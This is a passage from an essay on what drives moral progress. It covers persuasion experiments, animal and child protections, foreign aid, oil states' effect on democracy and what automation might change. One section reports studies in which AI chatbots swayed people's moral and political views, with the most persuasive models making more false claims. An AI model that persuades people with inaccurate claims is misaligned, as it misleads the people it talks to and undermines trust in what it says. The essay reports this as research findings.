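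A realist can reply that harm and fairness move nearly everyone because they are good reasons. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* gives this reply some support, finding that people who score higher on cognitive tests tend to favour positions with an argument advantage, even after allowing for education and income. Huemer would expect this if clear thinkers saw moral truths first. But people who are good at following arguments will also be quicker to accept whatever their society's shared premises imply, whether or not it is true.

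How people judge arguments about harm and fairness also depends on who they think counts morally and what they believe about the facts. Slaveholders could accept the Golden Rule because they did not apply it to the people they enslaved. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so an American in 1950 might have thought that harm arguments favoured disapproval. The researchers measured argument advantages only recently, and nobody can check whether they were the same before opinion changed. If they were not, the model does not explain why they changed, which is what a truth-tracking explanation most needs to account for.

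The theory may also depend on the wealth explanation. Strimling and colleagues cite research linking a secure childhood to greater reliance on harm and fairness in moral judgments. If prosperity produces people who ignore appeals to authority, wealth might determine whether moral views change at all, with arguments determining which issues change fastest.

### Experiments with arguments

Researchers can't tell from opinion trends whether arguments caused a change, so they run experiments that randomly assign people to hear arguments. Jansson and Strimling gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Strimling and colleagues say the results support their assumption that arguments about harm and fairness are generally more persuasive than other arguments, especially among liberals, though they admit earlier experiments gave mixed results.

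In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran a classroom experiment to test whether studying ethics changes students' behavior as well as their opinions. They assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a video, and held a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

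The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the rest. This is good evidence that moral teaching can change behaviour, at least for a while. However, the video, the discussion or the teaching assistant's manner may have caused the change, rather than reasoning.

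Arguments can also raise donations. Lindauer and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Peter Singer's argument that failing to help distant poor people is like letting a child drown in a pond. The argument increased giving about as much as a picture of a needy child did. In a contest that Schwitzgebel ran with the psychologist Fiery Cushman, people who read the winning argument gave an average of $3.98 from a possible $10 bonus, while people who read no argument gave $2.58. The winning argument described children going blind from a preventable disease, so it may have worked partly through sympathy. Both experiments measured a single decision made right after reading.

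Deliberative polls give people more time to reflect. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought a nationally representative group of 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own side's most expensive proposals. Reflection therefore moved people toward each other, and not always in a liberal direction. A year later, the participants still voted differently from a comparison group, which Fishkin and his colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

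People who change their moral opinions do not reliably change their conduct. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, which was not a clear difference. Years of professional reasoning seem to have affected the ethicists' beliefs much more than their diets.

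### Conversations with AI systems

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for each answer on different occasions. Participants' judgements moved toward the answer they saw, and most underestimated how much the advice influenced them. If the same source can push people toward opposite conclusions, their agreement with it is not evidence that those conclusions are true.

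*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Conversations changed opinions 41 to 52% more than written messages from the same models did, and 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the most persuasive versions also made more false claims.

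That last result counts against the idea that changes in people's views track the truth. People responded to what looked like evidence, which is how learning should work, but they could not reliably tell whether it was accurate. The study covered political issues in general, not only moral ones, and today's models may be more persuasive and more accurate. An AI system that helped people test their own reasons, without trying to persuade them, might have quite different effects.

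### Whether small effects add up

A single lesson or conversation usually changes the views of only a minority of people, but people hear moral arguments all their lives. Suppose arguments move average opinion by one point each year. If half of the accumulated gain fades each year, the total never exceeds two points. If a tenth fades, it levels off at about ten points. If nothing fades, it reaches 50 points after 50 years.

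Few experiments follow people long enough to show whether changes in their moral views last. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2023) found that students who heard one talk about meat, health and climate change bought less meat for three years. Both results suggest that some effects last, although the Miami conversations relied on people recalling times when others had judged them, and the talk did not make a purely moral case.

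Effects can also last because other people adopt the new view, a law follows, and the next generation grows up with it. An experiment that treats individuals separately doesn't measure this, so it may understate what arguments can achieve. It also doesn't measure the effect of organised efforts to persuade the same people of the opposite view, which may partly explain the change in American opinion after 2022.

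## Reforms for those who could not bargain

The students who took a class on the ethics of eating meat bought less of it afterwards, even though animals had no way to pressure them. The bargaining explanation predicts that beings that cannot strike, vote or revolt will gain nothing unless a stronger group wants the reform for its own reasons. The truth-tracking explanation predicts that they will gain, and that they will gain most where they suffer most. Animals, children and foreigners who receive aid are good test cases because all three depend largely on other people's goodwill.

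### Animals

Concern for animals is much older than modern liberalism, as Ashoka's edicts show. In 1641 the Massachusetts Bay Colony forbade cruelty to animals that people kept for their own use. Britain passed the first modern national law against animal cruelty in 1822, which punished people who mistreated horses, cattle and sheep. An 1835 act added dogs and outlawed bull-baiting and cockfighting.

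Two leading abolitionists, William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, helped found the society that enforced the 1822 act. Huemer would expect this overlap between causes. But respectable people also disliked the drinking and gambling at animal fights, and they gave up little by banning them. In 1802 the MP William Windham complained that the rich wanted to take away the sports of the poor while keeping their own. His complaint was fair, since hunting foxes with packs of dogs stayed legal in England until 2005.

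Most of the animals that people harm today are on farms, where protecting them makes food more expensive. Many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. The federal law on humane slaughter leaves out poultry, which make up the vast majority of the land animals that Americans kill for food. Campaigners have had more success when they asked voters directly:

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
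|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1978 | Animal protection law that led to the end of battery cages | 82% |
| Florida, 2002 | No crates for pregnant pigs | 55% |
| Arizona, 2006 | No crates for pregnant pigs or veal calves | 62% |
| California, 2008 | Room for hens, pigs and calves to turn around | 63% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Similar rules, also covering products from other states | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Stricter rules, also covering products from other states | 63% |
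| Switzerland, 2022 | End of intensive animal farming within 25 years | 37% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | End of large animal farms in the county | 15% |

The proposals that passed in America required little of voters. Few farms in Florida used the crates, and Massachusetts reportedly had one farm left that kept hens in small cages. Iowa, Minnesota and North Carolina, which raise the most pigs, do not let citizens put laws on the ballot. A proposal lost badly in Sonoma County, where many people earn their living from dairy and poultry farms, but it was also more radical than the others, so money may not fully explain the result.

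More than 7.5 million people voted for California's Proposition 12 in 2018, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* (2026). The measure bars the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals that cannot lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture estimated that the affected cuts of pork became about 20% more expensive in California. Because the state raises few pigs, most of the farmers who had to rebuild their barns lived elsewhere and could not vote on the measure.

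Those farmers' representatives fought the rules in Congress. In 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would have stopped states from applying such rules to outside producers, according to the petition *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*. Late that year, Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* (2026) announced that the proposal had been defeated.

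More than 40% of American laying hens now live outside cages, a gain for over 100 million birds. But Americans slaughter about 9 billion chickens a year for meat, and Proposition 12 does not cover them.

The number of animals people kill worldwide is still rising. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), based on United Nations data, reports that 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024, 1.85% more than the year before. The human population grew by 0.87% over the same period. The total excludes fish, which the data record only by weight.

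Nobody counts how many of these animals live in intensive systems. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, put the share at 74% of farmed land animals and over 90% of all farmed animals, including fish. They warn that the land animal figure relies on a source with unclear methods, and that the number of farmed fish alive at any time could be from 39 to 216 billion. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) finds the 74% reasonable, because the share in the United States, where records are better, is 99%. The 74% covers only animals alive at one moment. Chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, mostly in intensive farms, so the intensively farmed share of animals slaughtered must be higher.

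### Children

In August 1833, the British Parliament voted to free the slaves. The same month, it barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of those under thirteen. Richard Oastler, a leading campaigner, had compared the mills of Yorkshire to colonial slavery. Many of the law's supporters in Parliament were landowners, who did not employ children in mills and disliked the mill owners.

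Adults who worked in the mills had a more direct interest. In *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2005) explain child-labour laws without assuming that people care about children outside their own family. Children compete with unskilled adults for work, which holds down the adults' wages. A ban therefore benefits those adults, unless their own children bring in much of the family's income, and hurts employers who rely on children's small hands and low wages.

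Suppose, with invented numbers, that each working child earns 10 and that a ban on child labor would raise an adult's earnings from 100 to 115. A one-adult family with four working children would oppose the ban because its income would fall from 140 to 115, while a one-adult family with one working child would support it because its income would rise from 110 to 115.

Family size therefore affects politics, and the law in turn affects family size. If children can work, having more of them raises a family's income, and parents with large families vote to keep child labour legal. A ban leads parents to have fewer children, and they then want it to stay. Two countries with the same technology and the same moral views could settle permanently on opposite laws. Doepke and Zilibotti argue that a country moves from allowing child labour to banning it when technology raises the pay of educated workers,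 because parents then choose to have fewer children and send them to school.

They say this fits Britain, where regulation followed a period of rising wage inequality and coincided with smaller families and more schooling. It fits the compulsory schooling of 1880 better than the act of 1833, since British families did not begin to shrink quickly until the 1870s. The early laws probably owed more to outrage like Oastler's, and to adult workers who hoped that shorter hours for children would force the mills to close earlier for everyone.

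Elsewhere, Doepke and Zilibotti note that child labour sometimes began to decline before any law restricted it, as technology and living standards improved, though ending it seems to require regulation. In *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2009) use their theory to argue that well-meant foreign boycotts of goods made by children can delay a ban. If a boycott pushes children out of export factories and onto family farms, they no longer compete with adult factory workers, who then have less reason to demand one.

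The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000. That is a large improvement for people with almost no power of their own, but it is weak evidence that conscience drove the change if adult workers also benefited.

Laws against hitting children are better evidence, because no group of adults earns more when parents stop. Sweden became the first country to ban all physical punishment of children in 1979, and nearly 70 countries have now done so. The share of Swedes who thought that children sometimes needed physical punishment had already fallen from about half in the mid-1960s to about a quarter by the time of the ban, and it fell further to about a tenth by the mid-1990s.

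These bans also require little sacrifice from parents. Many no longer want the power they give up, and the Swedish ban carried no penalty of its own. Children also have an advantage that animals lack, since every voter was once a child and many voters love one. The change has not happened everywhere, and acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly in the worldwide data that Strimling and colleagues studied.

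### Foreigners who receive aid

Before the Second World War, rich countries had no regular programmes for helping poor people abroad. By 2024 they were giving 0.34% of their national income in aid. The OECD (2026) announced that this fell to 0.26%, or $174.3 billion, in 2025. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1% in one year, the largest drop on record.

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes three-quarters of the total fall in aid to the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9%, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before. Aid from individual donor countries to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%, and their humanitarian aid fell by 35.8%. The OECD expects a further decline of 5.8% in 2026.

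The fall from 0.34% to 0.26% saves someone with an income of $50,000 about $40 a year. In 2025 Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that the American cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The projection assumes that the cuts last and that nobody else replaces the funding, so the true number may be much lower. Even a tenth as many deaths would far outweigh the savings by almost any moral standard.

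The donors' economies grew by 1.7% in 2025, so poverty doesn't explain the cuts. Wealth also does little to explain who gives. Norway gave 1.03% of its income and the United States about 0.1%. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the United Nations target of 0.7%.

Fear explains more of the pattern in foreign aid. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid to pay for defence. Counting aid from the European Union's own institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, much of it in loans, which was more than all the world's least developed countries combined. Ukrainians badly needed the money, but they were also holding back an army that worried the donors. This pattern fits both the bargaining explanation and Buchanan and Powell's theory that concern for outsiders shrinks when people feel threatened.

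### Whether the powerless gain only where protection is cheap

The animal cases suggest that the powerless gain when others have to give up little to protect them, and lose when others would have to give up a lot. This can happen even if people care somewhat about the powerless. Suppose a voter gives the interests of chickens 1% of the weight he gives his own. He would support a reform that lost him 10 units of welfare and gained the chickens 5,000, because he counts their gain as 50. He would oppose a reform that lost him 1,000 and gained them 50,000, because he counts that gain as only 500, although the chickens would gain ten times as much.

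If he grows rich enough that losing 1,000 bothers him no more than losing 400 does now, he will support the second reform too, even though his concern for chickens has not changed. A growing list of protections is therefore poor evidence that people care more than they used to, because people with the same amount of concern also support more protections when they are richer or have better technology.

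Child labour and foreign aid do not fit the rule as neatly. Banning child labour was costly to mill owners and many poor families, but it happened anyway, probably because other adults stood to gain. Governments cut foreign aid by almost a quarter even though it was already cheap.

Aid had nobody at home who would suffer from its loss and could put pressure on the government to keep it. Governments have to approve the money again each year, whereas a law against cages stays in force until somebody repeals it, and farmers who have paid for new barns have a reason to defend it. Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment model implies the same result, since a promise to people without votes is only as reliable as the goodwill behind it. Low cost seems to help a reform pass, but for the reform to last, someone must have an interest in keeping it, or people's view of what is normal must change.

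### The limits of self-advocacy

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, draw a general warning from cases like these. Much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims spoke up, through persuasion, protest, strikes and organised movements. Even if moral progress has been real and had a reliable cause, a cause that works this way might never help beings that can't speak up. Progress would then stop with most of the remaining wrongs untouched.

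Chickens are a present-day example of those who cannot bargain, and people who do not exist yet are another. On many views in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, creating happy lives is good. If so, failing to create them might be a great loss that nobody could ever complain about.

Digital minds could be the hardest case. Chickens struggle and cry out, so a sympathetic person can notice their distress. Forethought points out that designers could build minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, which might still be wrong. Asking such minds how they felt would not settle whether it was wrong, because their designers would have built in the answer.

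The powerless already have some protection. California's Proposition 12 protects hens and Sweden's ban on corporal punishment protects young children, though neither group could campaign for these laws. Other people did so out of sympathy or because an argument had convinced them, and sometimes paid higher prices as a result. These cases refute the view that rights follow only from power. Self-advocacy is also different from leverage, since victims who persuade others without threatening them are relying on conscience too.

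The reply shows that sympathy and argument can bring about some reforms on their own, but not that they bring about enough. They have most helped those whom people live with or easily pity, such as children, dogs and horses, and least helped fish, probably the most numerous farmed animals. The truth-tracking view predicts that help will go where suffering is greatest, but it mostly has not. Future people have even weaker protections. Wales, for example, has a commissioner for future generations who can advise public bodies but cannot overrule them.

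### Concern for AI systems

AI systems may be the next test of whether reform reaches those who cannot bargain. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude AI models, effective 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude's interests matter morally.

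No AI system forced Anthropic to ban the bullying of Claude, so the ban is another small piece of evidence against a pure bargaining explanation. It also costs the company about as little as a protection can, since it does not limit the work that customers pay for. Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the ban is enforced mainly by Claude's ability to end the conversation.

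Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs are not conscious, and that a system trained to believe it might be conscious and might have rights could be impossible to control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he has since called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" and ruled it out at Microsoft for as long as he is there. His worry about control is serious, but it applies much more to what developers teach a model about itself than to a rule about how customers may treat it.

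Suleyman is more certain that AIs feel nothing than his own evidence allows, since he grants that the science of consciousness is not settled. His stronger argument is that Claude's uncertainty about its moral status is no evidence that it has moral status, because Anthropic trained it on a document that expresses the same uncertainty. But this argument also applies to a model trained to deny having feelings. If he is right, people cannot learn from either kind of testimony whether they are doing something wrong, and would have to find out from how the systems work.

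## Evidence from states that do not depend on their people's work

Unlike animals and small children, most adults in industrial countries have some bargaining power to lose, because their governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Oil states come closest to showing what happens when rulers can be rich without most of this help, so they are a good place to test the wealth explanation against the bargaining explanation.

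### What a rentier state is

Political scientists call these countries rentier states. The usual definition comes from Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became prime minister of Egypt, set four conditions:

- Rent predominates in the economy. Rent here means income from owning something, such as an oil field, and not from work or risk.
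- The rent comes from abroad.
- Only a few people help to produce it, while the rest distribute or spend it.
- The government receives most of it.

A rentier state's income has to come from abroad because a country's people cannot live on rent they pay one another unless some of them produce something. Foreign buyers of oil can support a country that produces little else. A country that lives on tourism is not a rentier state, even though its income comes from foreigners, because most of its people work for the money.

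In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, 2 to 3% of the labour force produced and distributed the oil, which supplied over 90% of government revenue. Beblawi thought citizens who paid almost no tax demanded less say in government. They still got a share of the oil money. Kuwait's ruler bought land from leading families at prices that bore little relation to its market value, and most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes "authoritarian bargains" across the Arab world, in which states provided welfare, jobs and security in return for political compliance.

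The definition is still in use, though the Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla now calls the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier" (Belfer Center, 2026). That description is fair for Dubai, whose economy relies mostly on trade, finance and property, but less so for Kuwait.

### Oil and the chance of becoming democratic

Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Those that exported more oil were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. But oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they judged that higher resource income accompanied less democracy in 8 and more in 19, and they found no clear pattern in the other 26. They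 concluded that oil and mineral wealth does not generally make countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They objected that an oil state's own past cannot reveal whether it would have become democratic sooner without oil. They also found that the pattern changed around 1980:

| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | Major oil producers | Other countries |
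|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 0.74% | 3.51% |

"Major producers" here means countries with oil income above $500 per person. Over the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, a yearly chance of 3.51% compounds to about 54%, and a yearly chance of 0.74% to about 15%.

Andersen and Ross plausibly attribute the change to who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favorable terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If this is right, oil protects rulers only when they receive the money. But differences in foreign pressure could also explain the timing. Many autocracies came under foreign pressure to hold elections in the 1980s and 1990s, while Western governments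 protected the Gulf monarchies whose oil they bought.

Oil's average effect on democracy is modest. An increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Oil explains only about 3% of the variation over time in oil producers' scores after 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because the figures average autocracies with democracies, where oil seems to matter less. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates how democratic individual countries would have been without their oil. After the peak of discoveries, their democracy scores were on average 8% below that estimate.

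Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled earlier research and found that oil was negatively associated with democracy worldwide, but that the relationship varied by region and institutions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that the pool contained 246 estimates from 29 studies. He adds that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

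Oil could help an autocrat in two main ways. He can leave people untaxed, so that they have less reason to demand a say, or he can spend the oil revenue on patronage, soldiers and police. Only the first depends on his not needing the people's money. An experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, which Ross describes, provides some direct evidence for it. Villagers monitored officials more closely when the experimenters introduced taxation, but not when they introduced windfall revenue.

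Not everyone accepts the general finding. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not control for older institutions that favour democracy, so history may explain part of the pattern. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* summarises research on the Arabian Peninsula suggesting that, without oil and foreign protection, a small monarchy such as Qatar might have been annexed by a neighbour and would then not appear in the data as an autocracy. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from consensus than it was a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus on a general curse, but they find substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

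Oil makes some countries much richer, and higher income might encourage democracy enough to cancel the harm that oil does to it. Ross reports that one study found roughly this, while later work concluded that the harm was larger than the benefit. Either way, oil money has not liberalised governments as the simple wealth explanation predicts. Oil's effect on values is harder to judge, because oil-rich countries also tend to differ from others in religion and region.

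### Democracies with oil or diamonds

Failing to become democratic is different from losing democracy. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested resource income's effect on both outcomes together, using data on 166 countries. By their estimates, a rise in resource income from 5% to 25% of GDP cuts an autocracy's odds of being democratic the next year by about 64%. The same rise cuts a democracy's odds of remaining one by about 5%, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

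This is less reassuring than it sounds, because all the countries that Wiens and colleagues class as highly dependent on resources (an average of at least 25% of GDP) are autocracies. Their result for democracies comes from countries that got most of their income from other sources. Other studies of democracies disagree. Some find that oil stabilises them, and a few find that it protects rich democracies but undermines poor ones.

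Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. Norwegians had held competitive elections for generations, and women had voted since 1913, before an oil company found the huge Ekofisk field in 1969. But the Norwegian state depends on its people's work. Most adults work and pay substantial taxes, and the government saves much of its oil revenue in a fund. Wiens and colleagues put the country in their low-dependence group. Norway is therefore evidence that a strong democracy can manage a large windfall, but it doesn't show that a democracy can do without its citizens' work.

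Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, and prospectors found diamonds there the following year. Diamonds came to supply most of its exports and a large share of government revenue, but the country has held regular elections since independence. One party won them all until 2024, when it lost heavily during a slump in diamond sales and the president conceded. Diamond money may have helped the party stay in office so long. Ross cites seven studies of local politics in which windfalls helped incumbents, but ruling parties elsewhere in southern Africa have lasted for decades without such wealth.

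Venezuela is the main case of an oil state losing its democracy, though not a simple one. It was a major oil exporter well before it established a lasting democracy in 1958, and for decades oil revenue helped rival parties share power without heavy taxes. Living standards fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and a shortage of oil money helped discredit the democratic system. In 1998, with oil prices very low, angry voters elected Hugo Chávez. A strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003 cut production sharply, but Chávez outlasted it and dismissed some 18,000 employees. Prices then soared, and the revenue paid for popular social programmes, which helped him dismantle the old democracy as he weakened the courts and the press. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, kept power even after oil income collapsed.

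None of the three was a rich democracy that later came to live mainly on resource income. Norway is the closest. If we count it, it is the only case, and it stayed a democracy, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of survival runs from 2.5% to 100%. Timor-Leste has remained democratic while living largely on oil and gas, but it is poor and had that income almost from independence. Guyana, which began producing oil in December 2019, may become a better test, though it was not rich before then either.

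There is still reason to expect established democracies to do better. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Liberalism Forever* that taking back the vote requires either broad consent or a coup, an obstacle that a ruler who never granted it doesn't face. But this protection is limited. In Venezuela, Chávez and Maduro kept holding elections while making them steadily less fair.

### Women's work and legal rights

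Rulers can treat people better or worse without changing who votes. In *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), Ross argued that oil production keeps women out of paid work. Oil exports raise local costs and the value of the currency, which makes it harder for other exporters to compete. Economists call this Dutch disease. The exporters it hurts include clothing factories, which in many countries give women their first jobs outside the home. Men's wages and state benefits also mean that fewer families need a second income. When fewer women have jobs, it is harder for women to organise, and politicians have less reason to seek their support.

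Critics of this theory think religion and family structure explain more. Few women have paid jobs in Jordan, which has almost no oil, while a large majority do in oil-rich Norway. The review *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026) reports that newer studies with stronger causal methods challenge the idea that extraction is simply a curse, and that some find benefits for people nearby. Oil money has also paid for girls' education in the Gulf, and women outnumber men at universities in Kuwait and Qatar.

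Oil prices fell sharply in 2014, and two years later the Saudi government announced a plan to diversify the economy and bring more women into work. It let women drive in 2018 and, in 2019, let adult women travel abroad without a male guardian's permission. Within a few years, the share of Saudi women in the labour force rose from under 20% to about 35%. This fits the idea that rulers extend rights when they need people's work.

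Saudi Arabia's reforms fit the idea that the government needed workers much better than the idea that it was morally persuaded. Weeks before the ban on women driving ended, the authorities arrested several women who had campaigned against it. A 2022 family law still gives a male guardian a role in a woman's marriage. But the government also wanted foreign investment and a better reputation, and many young Saudis welcomed the changes, so the need for workers was probably not the only cause.

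### Migrant workers

Gulf states need a lot of labour, but non-citizens do much of it. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Under the *kafala* system, a foreigner needs a local sponsor. Beblawi described citizens who lent their names to foreign tradesmen and professionals for a share of the proceeds, which made citizenship a source of rent. For labourers, the sponsor was usually the employer, who could often stop them changing jobs or leaving the country.

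These workers are essential as a group, but individually they have little power because the state can deport and replace them. After building workers went on strike in Dubai in 2013, the authorities ordered dozens of them to leave. Kuwait had about 400,000 Palestinian residents in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and civil servants. Most fled during the Iraqi occupation or had to leave after it because the Palestinian leadership had sided with Iraq. The bargaining explanation therefore needs a qualification, since being useful protects people only if they can withhold their work and their rulers cannot easily replace them.

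Conditions have improved in some places. Qatar removed exit permits for most workers, let them change jobs without their employer's consent and introduced a minimum wage that covered all workers from 2021. These changes came after it had won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup and faced years of criticism from unions and human rights groups. Those groups later reported that many employers still obstructed job changes and withheld wages. As with women's rights laws in other autocracies, reforms made under foreign scrutiny changed the law more than they changed practice. Many migrants nonetheless chose to come, because they could earn several times what they earned at home.

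### How closely oil resembles automation

An economy in which machines did nearly all the work would meet Beblawi's third condition better than any oil state, since hardly anyone would produce the income. It would not meet the second, because the income would be domestic. But Beblawi required foreign income only because somebody has to produce what the recipients consume, and machines could do that. Whether it met the fourth would depend on who owned the machines. If private companies kept most of the profit, governments would still need taxes, but they could collect them from a few firms instead of millions of workers.

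Oil states also depend on people more than their budgets suggest. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers, a tiny part of the labour force, went on strike and cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a small fraction of that, stopping the income on which the Shah relied. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. Bahrain's rulers survived mass protests in 2011 with the help of Saudi troops and a security force that included many foreign recruits. They still needed people to defend them, even though those people did not have to be their own citizens. Machines that replaced both oil workers and soldiers would remove leverage that people in oil states still have.

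The generosity of Gulf rulers is also hard to interpret, because it may have come partly from fear of revolt. As uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and Kuwait gave every citizen about $3,600 and free basic food.

Oil states also deal with countries that do depend on their people's work. They buy medicines, machinery and weapons from economies with educated workforces, so they can fall behind in science and still have its products. They care about their reputation among foreign investors and governments, and some of their critics can escape abroad. If most countries automated at about the same time, these outside influences would probably weaken. In all these respects, oil states may give too hopeful a picture of an automated economy.

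In other respects, oil states may give too bleak a picture of what automation would bring. Most were autocracies before the oil money arrived, whereas several of the countries leading in AI have long histories of elections and independent courts. Oil income also rises and falls with the oil price, while automation might make goods so cheap that rulers could support everyone at little cost to themselves. But rulers who could afford to support their people have not always done so. At the height of its oil boom, Equatorial Guinea had about a million people and an income per person close to that of some European countries, yet roughly half of its people still lacked clean water.

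## What the record predicts once AI does most work and fighting

Even oil states need workers and soldiers, but AI and robots could let rulers do without them. The effect on values would depend on why values improved in the past.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

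AI probably explains little of the fall in labor's share of US income so far, since Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates its start to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). Employers also still need workers despite the lower share, and a general strike would stop most of the economy.

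Armies still need people too. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, but both sides field hundreds of thousands of soldiers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner.

### Five predictions

If people won their rights by bargaining, automation should lead to few new concessions and growing pressure to withdraw old ones. Welfare payments would probably come under pressure first, because they cost the powerful most. Freedom of worship might last longer, since rulers often gain little by ending it. Votes also give people leverage, so this prediction depends on whether elections still decide who governs.

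The selection explanation predicts that whatever values help states and companies win will spread when strength comes from computing power, energy and machines. Those values need not be cruel. If a liberal country leads in AI, others may copy its laws along with its technology. But educating and protecting ordinary people would no longer make a country stronger, so competition would stop rewarding it.

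If rising wealth makes people more liberal, they should become more liberal as long as they share in the wealth AI creates. Inglehart and Welzel think this effect comes from growing up secure, and a large income may not make people feel secure if a government could stop it at any time. The gains may also be modest in countries that are already rich, where income and liberal values are less closely linked.

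The truth-tracking explanation predicts faster moral progress if AI helps people reason better about ethics and they act on what they learn. Some ethicists have condemned eating meat and eaten it anyway, which suggests that better reasoning alone would not be enough.

The contingency explanation gives no firm prediction, but it suggests that much could depend on who first controls the most capable systems and what they happen to believe.

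### The case that democracy will recede

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asked in a 2021 essay whether democracy is a fad, and said he would bet against it lasting. For most of the five thousand years that states have existed, nearly all were dictatorships. Democracy has been spreading for only about two centuries, and other trends of that length have reversed. Greek city-states gave up democracy after a few hundred years, and European witch-hunting surged in the sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth.

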